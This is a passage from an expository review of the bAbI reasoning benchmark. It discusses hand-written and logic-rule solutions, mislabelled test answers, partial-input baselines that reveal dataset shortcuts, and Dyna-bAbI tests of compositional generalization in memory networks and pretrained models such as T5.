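The pronoun tasks are especially easy. A pronoun in these stories always refers to whoever the previous sentence was about, so the program copies the names from that sentence. The task on two-argument relations is also simpler than the sample in the original paper suggests. The sample story has both "north of" and "west of", but Lee and colleagues report that the actual stories never mix the two axes. The program only needs the rules that north is the opposite of south and east is the opposite of west.

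The hand-written solution shows that the tasks are less independent than they look. A system can pass eighteen of them using one way of linking facts and some conventions about wording, so a score of eighteen doesn't necessarily reflect eighteen separate skills.

### Why directions need several relations

Path finding and positional reasoning do not fit this scheme, because north–south and east–west relations form separate chains. If the program stored only that the garden is linked to the office and the office to the bedroom, it could determine that a route exists but not the directions to follow.

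For path finding, Lee and colleagues represent each direction by a matrix that turns the vector of one place into the vector of another. "The garden is south of the office" becomes *g* = *So*, and "The office is south of the bedroom" becomes *o* = *Sb*, so *g* = *SSb*. The matrix for north, *N*, is the inverse of *S*, so *b* = *NNg*, and the way from the garden to the bedroom is "north, north". The program can find this by trying all sixteen pairs of directions and keeping the pair that leads from *g* to *b*.

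Positional reasoning requires different arithmetic. A person who goes north twice has moved two steps, but if one shape is below a second and the second is below a third, the first is still just "below" the third. The matrices for this task therefore satisfy *B*² = *B*, so applying "below" again changes nothing. Each of the four directions also gets its own part of the vector, so a statement about above or below doesn't change what is stored about left and right. In one story, the triangle is above the pink rectangle and the blue square is to the left of the triangle. The official answer is that the rectangle is to the right of the blue square, which follows only if "above" means straight above.

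Lee and colleagues hypothesized that most memory networks failed these two tasks because the tasks require keeping track of several relations. With 1,000 training questions, the best earlier results they list are 72% on positional reasoning and 36% on path finding. They also discuss the Neural Reasoner, a network that rewrites its question over several layers. It scored 97.9% and 87.0% with 10,000 training questions, but only 66.4% and 17.3% with 1,000. The entity network later passed both tasks with 10,000 questions. Networks can therefore learn to handle several relations, so the obstacle is at least partly the amount of training data.

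### Rules in logic, learned or written

Mitra and Baral, in *Addressing a Question Answering Challenge by Combining Statistical Methods* (2016), had a program find the rules itself from 1,000 training questions per task. A parser translates each sentence into an event, such as take(mary, apple) at time 3. Under two fixed rules, a state that has begun continues until some event ends it. The program has to learn which events begin and end which states.

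Suppose the training data list the football among the things Mary is carrying. She must have begun carrying it at some point, and the program finds that she grabbed it at time 1. It then replaces Mary, the football and the time with variables and deletes unnecessary conditions, which leaves the general rule that if *A* grabs *O*, then *A* begins to carry *O*. The program also needs examples of what is false, or it would learn that everyone always carries everything. To get them, it assumes that the answers are complete, so anything an answer leaves out is something Mary is not carrying.

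The learned rules answered every question correctly on nineteen tasks and 93.6% of the questions on induction, for an average of 99.68%. In the terms of the original challenge, this is better than any network trained on 1,000 questions. For path finding, the program needed only two new rules, plus the rules about opposite directions it had learned from task 4. However, it used labels for the supporting facts on tasks 17 and 20, and for every task Mitra and Baral specified by hand which events and states a rule could mention. Weston and colleagues had asked for a single model with no tuning for each task. Some of the learned rules are also narrow. For simple pronouns, the program learned five separate rules, one for each verb of movement in the training stories, and Mitra and Baral note that these would fail with any other verb.

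Even rules that take a line or two to write can be hard to discover, and much of the difficulty lies in limiting the search. The 2016 program had to work through each training set in parts. A follow-up, *Incremental and Iterative Learning of Answer Set Programs from Mutually Distinct Examples* (2018), used a better learning algorithm that could handle all 1,000 examples of a task together. It kept the hand-written limits on the rules and reached the same accuracy. *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets* (2025) paired a language model with another rule learner, which failed to solve tasks 2, 3 and 5 because there were too many possible rules to search.

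Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023), in *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning*, avoided this search by writing the rules themselves. They used GPT-3, an early large language model, only to translate the sentences, after showing it a few examples, such as "Max journeyed to the bathroom" translated as go(Max, bathroom). One set of rules about events and persistence covers thirteen of the tasks. For positional reasoning, another set places one object at (0, 0) and adds up offsets, with "left" as (−1, 0).

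| Task | GPT-3 with example questions | GPT-3 reasoning in steps | GPT-3 with logic rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Two supporting facts | 60.8% | 72.2% | 100% |
| 3 Three supporting facts | 39.6% | 54.1% | 100% |
| 17 Positional reasoning | 66.0% | 70.8% | 100% |
| 19 Path finding | 21.0% | 28.7% | 100% |
| Average over all twenty | 80.34% | 86.18% | 99.99% |

GPT-3 could evidently read the sentences well enough to get an almost perfect score with the rules, so most of its errors without them came from combining the facts incorrectly.

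A system built for the original bAbI paper also relied on extensive language processing, but it had no rules for combining facts. Weston and colleagues trained a *support vector machine*, a classifier that adds up weighted features of the text. One existing program replaced pronouns with names, and another identified the verb in each sentence and the role of each noun. Both programs had been trained on large amounts of hand-labeled text. The classifier was also trained with labels for the supporting facts. It selected up to three sentences using features such as which pairs of words they contain, how far apart they are and which comes first. A second classifier then chose the answer.

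This system averaged 79% and failed nine tasks. It did well on yes/no questions, negation and indefinite knowledge, which Weston and colleagues attribute to features that capture the match between question, fact and answer. It did much worse on tasks with three supporting facts, and sometimes on those with two. A task 3 story of 52 sentences has 22,100 possible sets of three, and many remained even after the system discarded sentences with no words in common. The comparison with the hand-written program is uncontrolled, but it suggests that help with grammar is less useful on these tasks than the simple rule that an object moves with the person carrying it.

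### Wrong labels and ambiguous evidence

Lee and colleagues traced the few questions their program missed to flaws in the data. Their program scored 99.8% on task 5, missing two of the 1,000 test questions. In two test stories, the official answer is based on an earlier time an object changed hands instead of the last time. Mitra and Baral also found two wrong answers in this test set and corrected them before scoring, so their 100% on the task is not strictly comparable with other results. Across all twenty tasks, Yang and colleagues' program disagreed with the official answers on two questions, both in task 5. They describe the questions as ambiguous.

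A network that scores 100% on the uncorrected test has therefore reproduced the errors. *Knowledge-driven Natural Language Understanding of English Text and its Applications* (2021), which presents the logic-based system SQuARE, argues that trained systems do this by learning the errors in the data, and calls their understanding shallow. The training set for task 5 does contain two similar errors, both in one story, but two examples are very little to learn from.

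The problem with the induction task is that members of the same kind can have different colors. In a story that Lee and colleagues print, Bernhard, Julius and Lily are lions, introduced in that order. Bernhard and Lily are green, and the last color in the story is Julius's yellow. The question is about a fourth lion, Brian. Mitra and Baral print two more cases, one about frogs and one about rhinos. Three simple rules give these answers:

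| Rule | Brian the lion | Bernhard the frog | Brian the rhino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common color of the kind | Green | Gray | Yellow |
| Color mentioned last for the kind | Yellow | Gray | Green |
| Color of the other member introduced last | Green | Gray | Green |
| Official answer | Green | Gray | Green |

Mitra and Baral concluded that the official answer follows the latest evidence. That explains their own two cases, but the lion story contradicts it if "latest" means the color mentioned last. The third rule fits all three stories, and the official supporting facts for the lion story also point to Lily, the last of the other lions to appear. Three stories are too few to confirm the rule. Even if it is correct, nothing in English favors it over the others, so a person without training examples would have to guess. This is hard to reconcile with Weston and colleagues' statement that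 the tasks are noise-free and that a human reader can score 100%. To score close to 100% on induction, a network has to learn a convention of the program that generated the stories.

These flaws make small differences between high scores hard to interpret. One question is worth 0.1 points on a single task and 0.005 points in the average over twenty tasks. On task 5 or 16, a gap of two or three tenths of a point may therefore mean only that one model reproduced more of the doubtful labels than another. The flaws affect the average less. The seven questions that the hand-written program missed lower its average by only 0.035 points, so they cannot account for the gap of 58 questions out of 20,000 between the best entity networks (0.5% error) and the best MEMO network (0.21%). Variation between runs is a bigger problem when comparing averages.

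### What a short solution shows about trained networks

Lee and colleagues warned that it "could be dangerous" to judge what a network can do from its bAbI scores alone, because most of the tasks can be solved with the same kind of inference. Their program contains no information about footballs or gardens except which names are objects and which are places, and it cannot parse sentences much more complicated than those in the stories. A perfect score alone therefore doesn't show that a network has learned more than this.

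A skill can be real even when a short rule is enough to perform it. Written addition has a short procedure, and a child who has learned it can add. A person who follows the football story probably also uses something like transitivity. A network that had learned this rule for any combination of people, objects and places would have learned a small but real piece of reasoning.

But the existence of the rule does not show that a network has found it, and the scores give some reason for doubt. In the hand-written program, induction uses the same multiplication as the tasks on chained facts, so one might expect a network with a general rule for linking facts to do well on all of them. The best DNC passed eighteen of the twenty tasks but got about half of the induction questions wrong. Ambiguous colors cannot explain so many errors, since the single rule that Mitra and Baral learned ignores the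 ambiguity and still scored 93.6%. The DNC may have learned separate procedures for separate tasks. A network may also have learned a simpler rule than transitivity, such as one that ignores the question.

With hand-written rules, by contrast, we can see how the program reached its answer. The SQuARE system can list its reasons in English, which its developers present as a sign of "true understanding". The list proves that the system used the stored facts and rules, but not that it knows anything beyond those rules. No bAbI score can prove that a network used stored facts and rules to reach its answers.

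Weston and colleagues anticipated hand-written solutions and replied that they miss the point, because the tasks test whether a system can learn. They kept the data artificial because, they argued, researchers working with large collections of real text tend to settle for simple statistical models that do well without understanding anything, and synthetic tasks can help them break this habit. In *Cognitive science in the era of artificial intelligence*, Dupoux (2016) favored the opposite direction for research on how infants learn language, calling for computational work to move from toy problems to the full complexity of the learning situation.

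The tasks still have value even though hand-written rules can solve them. Lee and colleagues gave their program a parser, the idea of containment, the pairs of opposite directions, and the order of morning and evening. A memory network starts with random weights and has to learn what it needs from stories, questions and answers. The rule learner that failed on tasks 2, 3 and 5 in 2025 shows that such learning is not trivial, even when the rules are short.

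But the reply does not support the claim that a high-scoring network understands language, because a network can solve the tasks by learning no more than the hand-written program contains. The reply also depends on the original limit of 1,000 training questions per task. The entity network needed ten times as many to pass all twenty tasks, so its success is weaker evidence about learning than the test was meant to provide.

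## Tests with the question or the story removed

A network might pass a task with a rule even simpler than the hand-written ones, such as one that ignores the question. Researchers can look for such rules by training a network without the question and measuring its score. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (2018), Kaushik and Lipton did this for all twenty bAbI tasks and also trained networks without the story. Such networks are called *partial-input baselines*. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) lists other uses of the method, including tests of questions about images and of *language inference*, in which a system judges whether one sentence follows from another.

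### How the test works

Kaushik and Lipton used a key-value memory network, a variant of the end-to-end memory network that can search one version of a text and read from another. For bAbI they used the story for both, so their network worked much like an end-to-end one. It made three hops and used vectors of 128 numbers.

The *story-only* test pairs each story with a randomly chosen question but keeps the original answer. The football story might then come with the question "Where is the milk?" and still have the answer "office". The question no longer has anything to do with the answer, so the network can learn only from the story. The *question-only* test keeps each question with its answer and randomizes the story. The network's design is the same in both tests and in ordinary training.

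The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column shows how far the network with both inputs is ahead of the better of the other two.

| Task | Story and question | Question only | Story only | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Single supporting fact | 100 | 18 | 53 | 47 |
| 2 Two supporting facts | 100 | 17 | 86 | 14 |
| 3 Three supporting facts | 39 | 22 | 60 | −21 |
| 4 Two-argument relations | 100 | 22 | 59 | 41 |
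| 5 Three-argument relations | 99 | 34 | 31 | 65 |
| 6 Yes/no questions | 100 | 50 | 48 | 50 |
| 7 Counting | 94 | 48 | 85 | 9 |
| 8 Lists and sets | 97 | 34 | 79 | 18 |
| 9 Simple negation | 99 | 64 | 63 | 35 |
| 10 Indefinite knowledge | 98 | 44 | 47 | 51 |
| 11 Basic coreference | 94 | 17 | 71 | 23 |
| 12 Conjunction | 100 | 15 | 74 | 26 |
| 13 Compound coreference | 94 | 18 | 94 | 0 |
| 14 Time | 96 | 18 | 50 | 46 |
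| 15 Basic deduction | 100 | 34 | 64 | 36 |
| 16 Basic induction | 48 | 26 | 47 | 1 |
| 17 Positional reasoning | 57 | 48 | 48 | 9 |
| 18 Size reasoning | 93 | 91 | 53 | 2 |
| 19 Path finding | 30 | 10 | 21 | 9 |
| 20 Agents' motivations | 100 | 70 | 100 | 0 |
| Average | 87 | 35 | 62 | |

Without the question, the network averaged 62%, including 86% on task 2 and 100% on task 20. The 2015 LSTM averaged only 49% with both the story and the question. Without the story, the network scored near chance on most tasks. The clearest exception was size reasoning, where it scored 91% from the question alone.

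Kaushik and Lipton conclude that some of the tasks "are easier than one might think", but do not investigate what rules the networks learned. The explanations below are inferences from sample stories and how the stories are generated.

### Naming the last place

A simple rule for any "where" question is to name the last place in the story. Spiegelhalter, Franke and Hutter (2025), in *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities*, print a short sample of every task from the public generator. On the five tasks that ask for somebody's or something's current place, the rule gives these answers:

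| Task | Story | Question | Correct answer | Last place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Daniel went to the office. Mary moved to the garden. | Where is Mary? | Garden | Garden |
| 2 | John grabbed the apple. Sandra grabbed the football. John moved to the bathroom. | Where is the apple? | Bathroom | Bathroom |
| 11 | John journeyed to the bedroom. Following that he went to the garden. | Where is John? | Garden | Garden |
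| 12 | John and Mary went to the garden. Sandra and Mary went to the bedroom. | Where is John? | Garden | Bedroom |
| 13 | John and Sandra journeyed to the kitchen. After that they journeyed to the bathroom. | Where is Sandra? | Bathroom | Bathroom |

The rule is right four times out of five, but it is more likely to work on stories this short. It gets only two of six questions right on the samples that Weston and colleagues printed for the same tasks in 2015. *Deconstructing bAbI Task 1* (2016) includes a longer story from task 1, with five questions and two new sentences before each. The rule gets only the fourth question right, because that is the only one about the person who moved last.

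The rule of naming the last place mentioned probably works best on compound coreference (task 13). The network scored 94% there both with and without the question, and the LSTMs in two earlier studies, one trained on 1,000 questions and the other on 10,000, also scored 94%. Four networks would probably get the same score if they had all learned the same rule and about 6% of the test questions were exceptions to it. Naming the last place would produce that score if nearly all the questions are about the pair that moved last.

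On task 1, a network could get the story-only score of about 53% simply by tracking where everyone is and choosing the place with the most people, which is the best guess without knowing whom the question is about. If four people are spread at random over six places and the question is equally likely to be about each person, this guess is right 46% of the time. With only two people in the story so far, it is right 58% of the time.

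### Stories that allow only one question

Always answering with the last place mentioned does not fully explain the 86% score on task 2. This rule fails on the 2015 sample, in which John is in the playground and picks up the football, and Bob then goes to the kitchen. The rule gives the kitchen as the answer, but the football is in the playground.

A better explanation may be that many stories allow only one question. Task 2 always asks where an object is, and the football is the only object in that story. In the sample with the apple and the football, the story doesn't include Sandra's location, so the question has to be about the apple. A network that has learned to locate an object by finding its carrier can answer such questions without receiving them as input.

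This explanation would account for the 86% score only if about two thirds of the questions were of this kind, assuming the network answered all of those correctly and 58% of the others, as in the two-person case above. Some stories don't fit it, such as the one used earlier to inspect the entity network, in which people move both the milk and the football. Anyone with the data could check this by counting the objects each story mentions before the question.

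The same explanation fits other tasks with high story-only scores. In the counting sample, John is the only person who has picked anything up, so he is the natural subject of "How many objects is John holding?" In the sample for task 3, the apple is the only object whose earlier location is known.

A network that gets a high story-only score by naming the last place has learned nothing about footballs or who is carrying them. One that tracks the only object in the story still has to combine two facts, the skill that task 2 is supposed to test. *Artifacts or Abduction* raises a similar issue in its title. Language models that answer multiple-choice questions without the question might exploit flaws in the test, or they might infer the missing question. Kaushik and Lipton's scores cannot show which method the networks used on bAbI.

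### Fixed sizes and fixed motives

The shortcut in size reasoning (task 18) depends on the names of the objects. In the public generator, a chocolate always has size 0.5 and a box of chocolates size 1. The other objects are a box, a chest, a container and a suitcase, which have no preset size. If these four are always larger than the chocolates, the answers to many questions never change from story to story:

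| Question | Answer without the story |
|---|---|
| Does the chocolate fit in the suitcase? | Always yes |
| Does the chest fit in the box of chocolates? | Always no |
| Does the container fit in the suitcase? | Depends on the story |

A network can memorize the fixed answers and guess the rest. Six objects allow 30 possible questions, counting each pair in both directions, and the 12 that compare two of the larger objects depend on the story. If all 30 were equally common, this method would score 80%. It would reach 91% only if about 18% of the questions depended on the story. The proportions in the published 2015 data may differ from those in the rewritten generator.

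This shortcut may also explain why some LSTMs scored above 90% on size reasoning while others stayed near 50%. The high-scoring ones may have learned the fixed answers and little else. The task is supposed to test whether a reader can chain comparisons, but these questions don't require it. People can also tell without a story that a suitcase won't fit in a box of chocolates.

In the task on agents' motivations (task 20), each motive goes with one room, according to Spiegelhalter and colleagues, such as "tired" with the bedroom and "bored" with the garden. In the sample they print, Jason is tired and travels to the bedroom, and the question is "Why did Jason go to the bedroom?" A model can therefore answer "tired" from the question alone. It can't do this for a question like "Where does Daniel go?", which would explain why the question-only score is 70% rather than 100%.

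The story-only score of 100% means that the story also determines which kind of answer is needed. Presumably, if the last sentence says that Jason went to the bedroom, the question is why, and if it says that he is tired, the question is where he will go. In the 2015 sample, however, two questions follow the same story, with the answers "kitchen" and "hungry". A network given only the story cannot get both right, so such cases must be very rare or absent in the test data.

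Spiegelhalter and colleagues found further signs of this problem when they trained a language model with 1.7 billion parameters on bAbI stories with many new names and places. They left task 20 out of the training data because preliminary experiments showed that the model memorized pairs of motives and rooms and could not handle new ones. Memorizing pairs is partly legitimate, since Weston and colleagues wanted a system to learn "that hungry people might go to the kitchen", but a few such pairs are enough for a perfect score.

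### How much the shortcuts matter

On some tasks, a small lead over the partial-input networks shows little, because the network with both inputs also did badly. It scored 39% on task 3, 48% on induction, 57% on positional reasoning and 30% on path finding. The task 3 result is especially odd because the network scored 21 points higher without the question. A network given the question could learn to ignore it, so the lower score must come from a failure in training. Kaushik and Lipton give a single score for each test and don't report variation between seeds, so a bad seed could be the cause.

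The evidence of shortcuts is clearest on tasks where the full network did well and a network given only part of the input came close: counting, compound coreference, size reasoning and motivations. The evidence on task 2 is slightly weaker. The full network answered all of that task's questions correctly, so it must have used the question in at least the 14% of cases that the story-only network got wrong.

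The question matters much more on other tasks. Removing it reduced accuracy by 47 points on task 1, 68 on three-argument relations, 52 on yes/no questions and 51 on indefinite knowledge. On the yes/no questions, the story-only score is no better than chance, so a network that passes this task must compare the question with the story in some way.

On task 2, the 2015 LSTM scored 20%, while the memory network given only the story scored 86%. Most of the memory network's advantage on this task therefore does not require matching a question to the relevant sentences, the ability its developers credited for its success. Kaushik and Lipton warn that without partial-input baselines, nobody can tell whether a new design improves scores for the reason its developers give or because it is better at classifying stories.

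SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, is much less vulnerable to this. Another network that Kaushik and Lipton tested scored 79.1 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answer when given both the question and the passage, 4.0 with only the question, and 14.8 with only the passage. The difference is partly because a SQuAD answer can be any stretch of words in the passage, while many bAbI questions have only two or six possible answers, so guesses are more often right.

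### Shortcuts that the test misses

Low partial-input scores do not prove that a task is free of shortcuts. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) gives an example from language inference, where the task is to decide whether "The young boy is crying" contradicts a sentence describing a boy smiling at a camera. The model got this wrong when given only the sentence about crying. It got it right when also given the single word "camera", because in similar training examples the child near the camera was smiling. This shortcut depends on words from both sentences, so a test that uses only one of them can miss it.

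Three-argument relations (task 5) has the same weakness, although its lead of 65 points is the largest in the table and suggests that it needs both inputs the most. A network can often answer "Who gave the cake to Fred?" by naming the other person in the sentence about the cake. It needs the question to rule out Fred and the story to find the other name.

### Whether a network uses the shortcut

A high score from a network trained on only the story or only the question shows that this part of the input is enough to predict many answers. It does not prove that a network trained on both uses the same shortcut. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) points out that the partial-input network is a different network, trained on different data. Testing a network without the question after training it on both doesn't solve this problem. The network has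 never seen a story without a proper question, so any change in its answers might just be a reaction to unfamiliar input.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this directly for language inference. They trained RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, on data with known shortcuts. It scored 91% on a standard test set with both sentences and 70% with only one. They then took 600 examples that simpler models could answer with a shortcut and rewrote the other part of the input so that the correct answer changed. In one example, the statement to be judged was that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. They kept that statement and changed the other sentence from a girl walking an ox in a green field to a girl riding an ox through the Sahara.

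A model that looked only at the statement would get the rewritten examples wrong. RoBERTa was right between 75% and 90% of the time for seven of the eight kinds of change, and 42% for the eighth. A simpler model that relied on word counts was right on only 16% of the rewritten examples from the standard data set. RoBERTa therefore mostly used both inputs, even though the training data would often have allowed it to ignore one. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high partial-input score is a warning sign but doesn't prove that models ignore part of the input.

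RoBERTa is much larger than the networks in the bAbI experiments and had already been trained on English text, so a shallow network trained only on bAbI might rely more on shortcuts. A similar test would be easy to run on bAbI. After a story that leaves Mary in the office and John in the garden, researchers could ask the network where each of them is. A network whose answer doesn't depend on the question would give the same answer both times, so it could get at most one right.

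### Did the 2015 LSTM use the question?

The 2015 LSTM is a good candidate for such a test because its scores are within three points of the story-only scores on ten tasks (1, 4, 6, 9 to 13, 17 and 18). Neither Weston and colleagues nor Kaushik and Lipton make this comparison.

Five of these matches mean little. On yes/no questions, negation, indefinite knowledge, positional reasoning and size reasoning, there are only two or three possible answers, and a network can reach about the same score by always giving the most common one. The other five are more informative, because the story-only scores are far above what the question alone allows:

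| Task | LSTM, 2015 | Story only | Question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Single supporting fact | 50 | 53 | 18 |
| 4 Two-argument relations | 61 | 59 | 22 |
| 11 Basic coreference | 72 | 71 | 17 |
| 12 Conjunction | 74 | 74 | 15 |
| 13 Compound coreference | 94 | 94 | 18 |

The LSTM scored about as well as a model would if it learned everything useful in the story and hardly used the question. If that is how it worked, its best result, 94% on compound coreference, doesn't show that it could work out whom "they" refers to. It did use the question on at least one task, since it got 70% on three-argument relations, where neither input alone gives more than 34%. On tasks 2 and 3 it scored 20%, far below the story-only scores of 86% and 60%, so it failed to learn even what can be learned from the story alone.

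However, two networks can get similar scores while giving different answers. An LSTM might use the question every time but lose track of people in longer stories, and still score 72%. The comparison also involves two kinds of network, and an LSTM trained without the question might score lower than a memory network trained the same way. Training an LSTM with randomly assigned questions would show whether it does.

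The amount of training may also differ. The LSTM was trained on 1,000 questions per task, but Kaushik and Lipton do not state how many they used for their networks. Their 100% on task 2 suggests 10,000, because the best memory network that Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained separately on this task with 1,000 questions reached 91.7%. But Kaushik and Lipton's 39% on task 3 is below the 60% that the same kind of network reached with 1,000. They also write that their network encodes the story as a *bag of words*, which discards word order, yet it got 100% on task 4, which Weston and colleagues designed so that such an encoding would fail. Their program may have kept some word-order information that the paper does not mention.

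Increasing the training set to 10,000 questions per task raised an LSTM's score on task 1 to 100%, which it could not have reached without using the question. The same increase hardly changed its scores on the conjunction and compound coreference tasks.

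## Tests on stories built differently from the training stories

Nearly all the scores so far come from test stories generated by the same script as the training stories. A network can do well on them with a rule that works only for the kind of story found in one task. Tamari and colleagues rebuilt the story generator to test whether networks that solve the original tasks can also handle stories that combine elements of several tasks.

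### Combining elements of different tasks

The new generator, Dyna-bAbI, simulates the same small world and uses the same names and verbs. A user lists the events, wordings and question types a story may contain, sets its length, and can filter out easy questions, whereas the original generator runs a fixed script for each task. The only change to the language is the removal of the word "there", because the original stories sometimes use it confusingly. In one, Daniel goes to the office and the next sentence is "Sandra grabbed the milk there", although Sandra is in the garden.

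In the twelve tasks that Tamari and colleagues used (1 to 3 and 5 to 13), many combinations of wording, events and questions never occur. Pronouns, pairs of names, negation and "either … or" appear only in sentences about where people are or go, never in sentences about someone picking up, dropping or giving an object. Yes/no questions come only with stories in which people do nothing but move. Questions about where an object was earlier never come with stories in which someone gives an object to someone else.

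These gaps allow a test of *compositional generalization*, the ability to handle new combinations of elements that each appeared in training. In the smallest test, a network trains on tasks 2 and 11, which cover carried objects and pronouns, and then gets stories that contain both. One story could be "Daniel went to the kitchen. John grabbed the milk. Following that he went to the garden," with the question "Where is the milk?"

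| What the reader has to work out | What the training stories contain |
|---|---|
| John has the milk | The same kind of sentence, in task 2 |
| "He" is John | "He" only after a sentence in which someone moves, in task 11 |
| The milk goes to the garden with John | Carriers who move, but always under their own names, in task 2 |

Lee and colleagues' hand-written program would answer "garden" because it matches "he" to the person the previous sentence was about. A network could instead have learned that "he" is the person who moved last. That rule is never wrong in task 11, but in this story it would put Daniel in the garden and leave John and the milk where they were.

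Weston and colleagues did not design the original bAbI tasks to test models on stories built differently from the training stories. According to Tamari and colleagues, Weston's group considered such transfer an important goal but outside the scope of their work.

### Accuracy on mixed stories

Tamari and colleagues trained each model on 9,000 questions per task from the original data and tested it on both ordinary and mixed stories. They included the entity network and STM, which was then the memory network with the best published bAbI results. For each of these two, they kept the best of ten runs. They compared them with general question-answering models: BiDAF, which has no pretraining, and the pretrained language models RoBERTa and T5 (220 million parameters).

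| Training tasks | Test stories | Entity network | STM | BiDAF | RoBERTa | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ordinary | 99.0% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| 2 | Mixed | 72.0% | 67.6% | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| 7 | Ordinary | 96.8% | 99.4% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| 7 | Mixed | 22.2% | 26.7% | 30.5% | 57.7% | 49.6% |
| 12 | Ordinary | 96.2% | 99.3% | Not tested | Not tested | 99.5% |
| 12 | Mixed | 32.0% | 35.7% | Not tested | Not tested | 67.4% |

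BiDAF and RoBERTa could not be tested on the twelve-task set because they answer by marking words in the story, which doesn't work for yes/no questions or counts. An earlier version of the paper reported a higher T5 score on the seven-task mixture, 62.7%.

The entity network's 22% on seven tasks is not much better than picking one of six places at random. Its score on the twelve-task mixture is higher, probably because the mixture also has yes/no and counting questions, which are easier to guess.

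The larger mixtures add difficulties besides new combinations. The twelve-task test questions require 3.7 supporting facts on average, compared with 1.4 in training, and the stories have 20 sentences instead of 11. A network could fail them because it cannot chain four facts of any kind. The two-task mixture isolates the effect of new combinations better, because its questions require about two facts in both training and testing, and its test stories are only slightly longer than its training stories. STM's error rate still rose from almost zero to a third.

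Tamari and colleagues conclude that pretraining matters much more for such generalization than a specialized architecture. Their larger comparison supports this for the seven-task mixture, where nine general models without pretraining scored 31% to 44% and ten with pretraining scored 48% to 80%. But pretraining was not necessary on the two-task mixture, where FusionNet and an extended BiDAF scored 99.5% without it. QANet, also without pretraining, scored 67.7%. Network design seems to matter a great deal on this mixture, although the designs built specially for bAbI were among the worst.

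The comparison with pretrained models is also not quite equal. T5 was pretrained on a huge number of sentences in which a pronoun follows "grabbed" or "dropped", so this combination is new only to the networks trained from scratch on the bAbI stories. T5's lead is therefore partly due to its pretraining.

### Gifts, and rules that the training stories leave open

One could object that some mixed questions are unfair because nothing in the training stories determines the answer. In the simulated world, a person can only give something to someone in the same place, so after "Jeff went to the kitchen" and "Jeff handed the apple to Daniel", Daniel must be in the kitchen. But only tasks 5 and 7 include giving, and neither asks where anyone is, so a network trained on these tasks has no way to learn that the giver and receiver must be in the same place.

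Tamari and colleagues examined the gift questions separately in the seven-task mixture:

| Supporting facts | Questions | BiDAF | RoBERTa | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 334 | 53.3% | 93.4% | 86.8% |
| Two, no gift | 734 | 51.5% | 82.3% | 71.8% |
| Two, with a gift | 99 | 3.0% | 7.1% | 5.1% |
| Three, no gift | 1,365 | 24.6% | 47.2% | 44.3% |
| Three, with a gift | 468 | 4.3% | 7.1% | 15.2% |

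On the gift questions, all three models scored below random guessing among six places. They probably followed a specific wrong rule, such as answering with the last place the story explicitly gives for the receiver. Even the pretrained models, whose training text must have described many gifts, did not use that information here.

The objection holds for these questions, but they make up only 567 of the 3,000 in the test. Without them, T5's score rises from about 50% to 58%. The breakdown does not include the entity network and STM, but their total scores show that they could have scored at most 27% and 33% on the other questions, even if they got every gift question wrong. The two-task mixture contains no gifts.

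A milder version of the objection applies to pronouns. The training stories do not show whether "he" can refer to someone who has just grabbed something, since the broad rule and the narrow one both fit them perfectly. Something other than the stories must therefore determine which rule a learner adopts. FusionNet and BiDAF evidently adopted the broad rule without having learned it from other texts, so it is reasonable to expect the same of a network said to reason about stories.

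### Richer training stories

Tamari and colleagues tried two ways of improving T5's training data. One kept the original stories and added questions about where the people and objects are, including after a gift, which addresses the objection about gifts. The other generated new, more varied stories with a roughly equal number of questions for each number of supporting facts. The researchers still kept some combinations out of the training data. For example, pronouns appeared only in sentences about movement.

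| Training stories for T5 | Training questions (7 tasks / 12 tasks) | Mixed, 7 tasks | Mixed, 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63,000 / 108,000 | 49.6% | 67.4% |
| Original, with extra questions | 190,158 / 368,831 | 71.6% | 72.2% |
| More varied | 17,000 / 24,772 | 95.8% | 84.8% |

The paper describes the gain from extra questions as marginal, which is fair for twelve tasks, but on seven tasks the gain is 22 points. Even after T5 had seen where people are when they exchange gifts, it got 28% of the questions wrong on both mixtures, so missing information about gifts was not its only problem.

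Varied stories helped more, even with less than a tenth as many questions. They also made the training more like the test, because they included questions with three or more supporting facts. On the twelve-task mixture, T5 then scored 99% on questions with one supporting fact, 96% on those with two and 81% on those with three or more. Its accuracy on the harder questions varied widely between combinations of elements. It did relatively well on counting and lists, perhaps because the stories always state explicitly when someone gains or loses an object.

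To check that the mixed questions are learnable, the researchers gave T5 a little extra training on mixed stories that were not in the test. With 500 examples per type of question, accuracy rose above 90% on both the seven-task and the twelve-task mixture. T5 therefore has the capacity to answer these questions, but after this training the combinations were no longer new to it. The check does not show whether the smaller memory networks could learn to answer the mixed questions.

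### Contradictory answers

After training on the varied stories, T5 sometimes contradicted itself. Tamari and colleagues print a story of twenty sentences, of which these matter for where Bill is:

| Line | Sentence | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Bill and Jeff moved to the park. Following that they journeyed to the bathroom. | Jeff is in the bathroom |
| 4–5 | Jeff picked up the apple. Following that he dropped the apple. | The apple is in the bathroom |
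| 15 | Bill got the apple. | Bill is in the bathroom |

In between, line 3 places Bill "either in the hallway or the office". When asked "Where is Bill?", T5 correctly answered "bathroom". When asked "Is Bill in the bathroom?", it answered "maybe". In the original tasks, "maybe" is the usual answer to a question about someone placed in one of two rooms, so T5 may have based its answer on the phrase "either … or" rather than on what happened later.

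The researchers took all 446 yes/no questions in the mixed test whose correct answer was "yes" and asked each again as a "where" question. T5 got both versions right in 209 cases and both wrong in 88. In 4 cases it answered "yes" but did not name the right place. In the other 145 it named the right place but did not answer "yes", which is 41% of the 354 cases where it named the right place.

T5 did even worse when a story had two uncertain locations. Suppose John is in the bedroom or the kitchen, and Daniel is in the school or the bedroom. If John drops a football and Daniel picks it up, both must be in the bedroom, but T5 always answered "maybe" to "Is John in the bedroom?"

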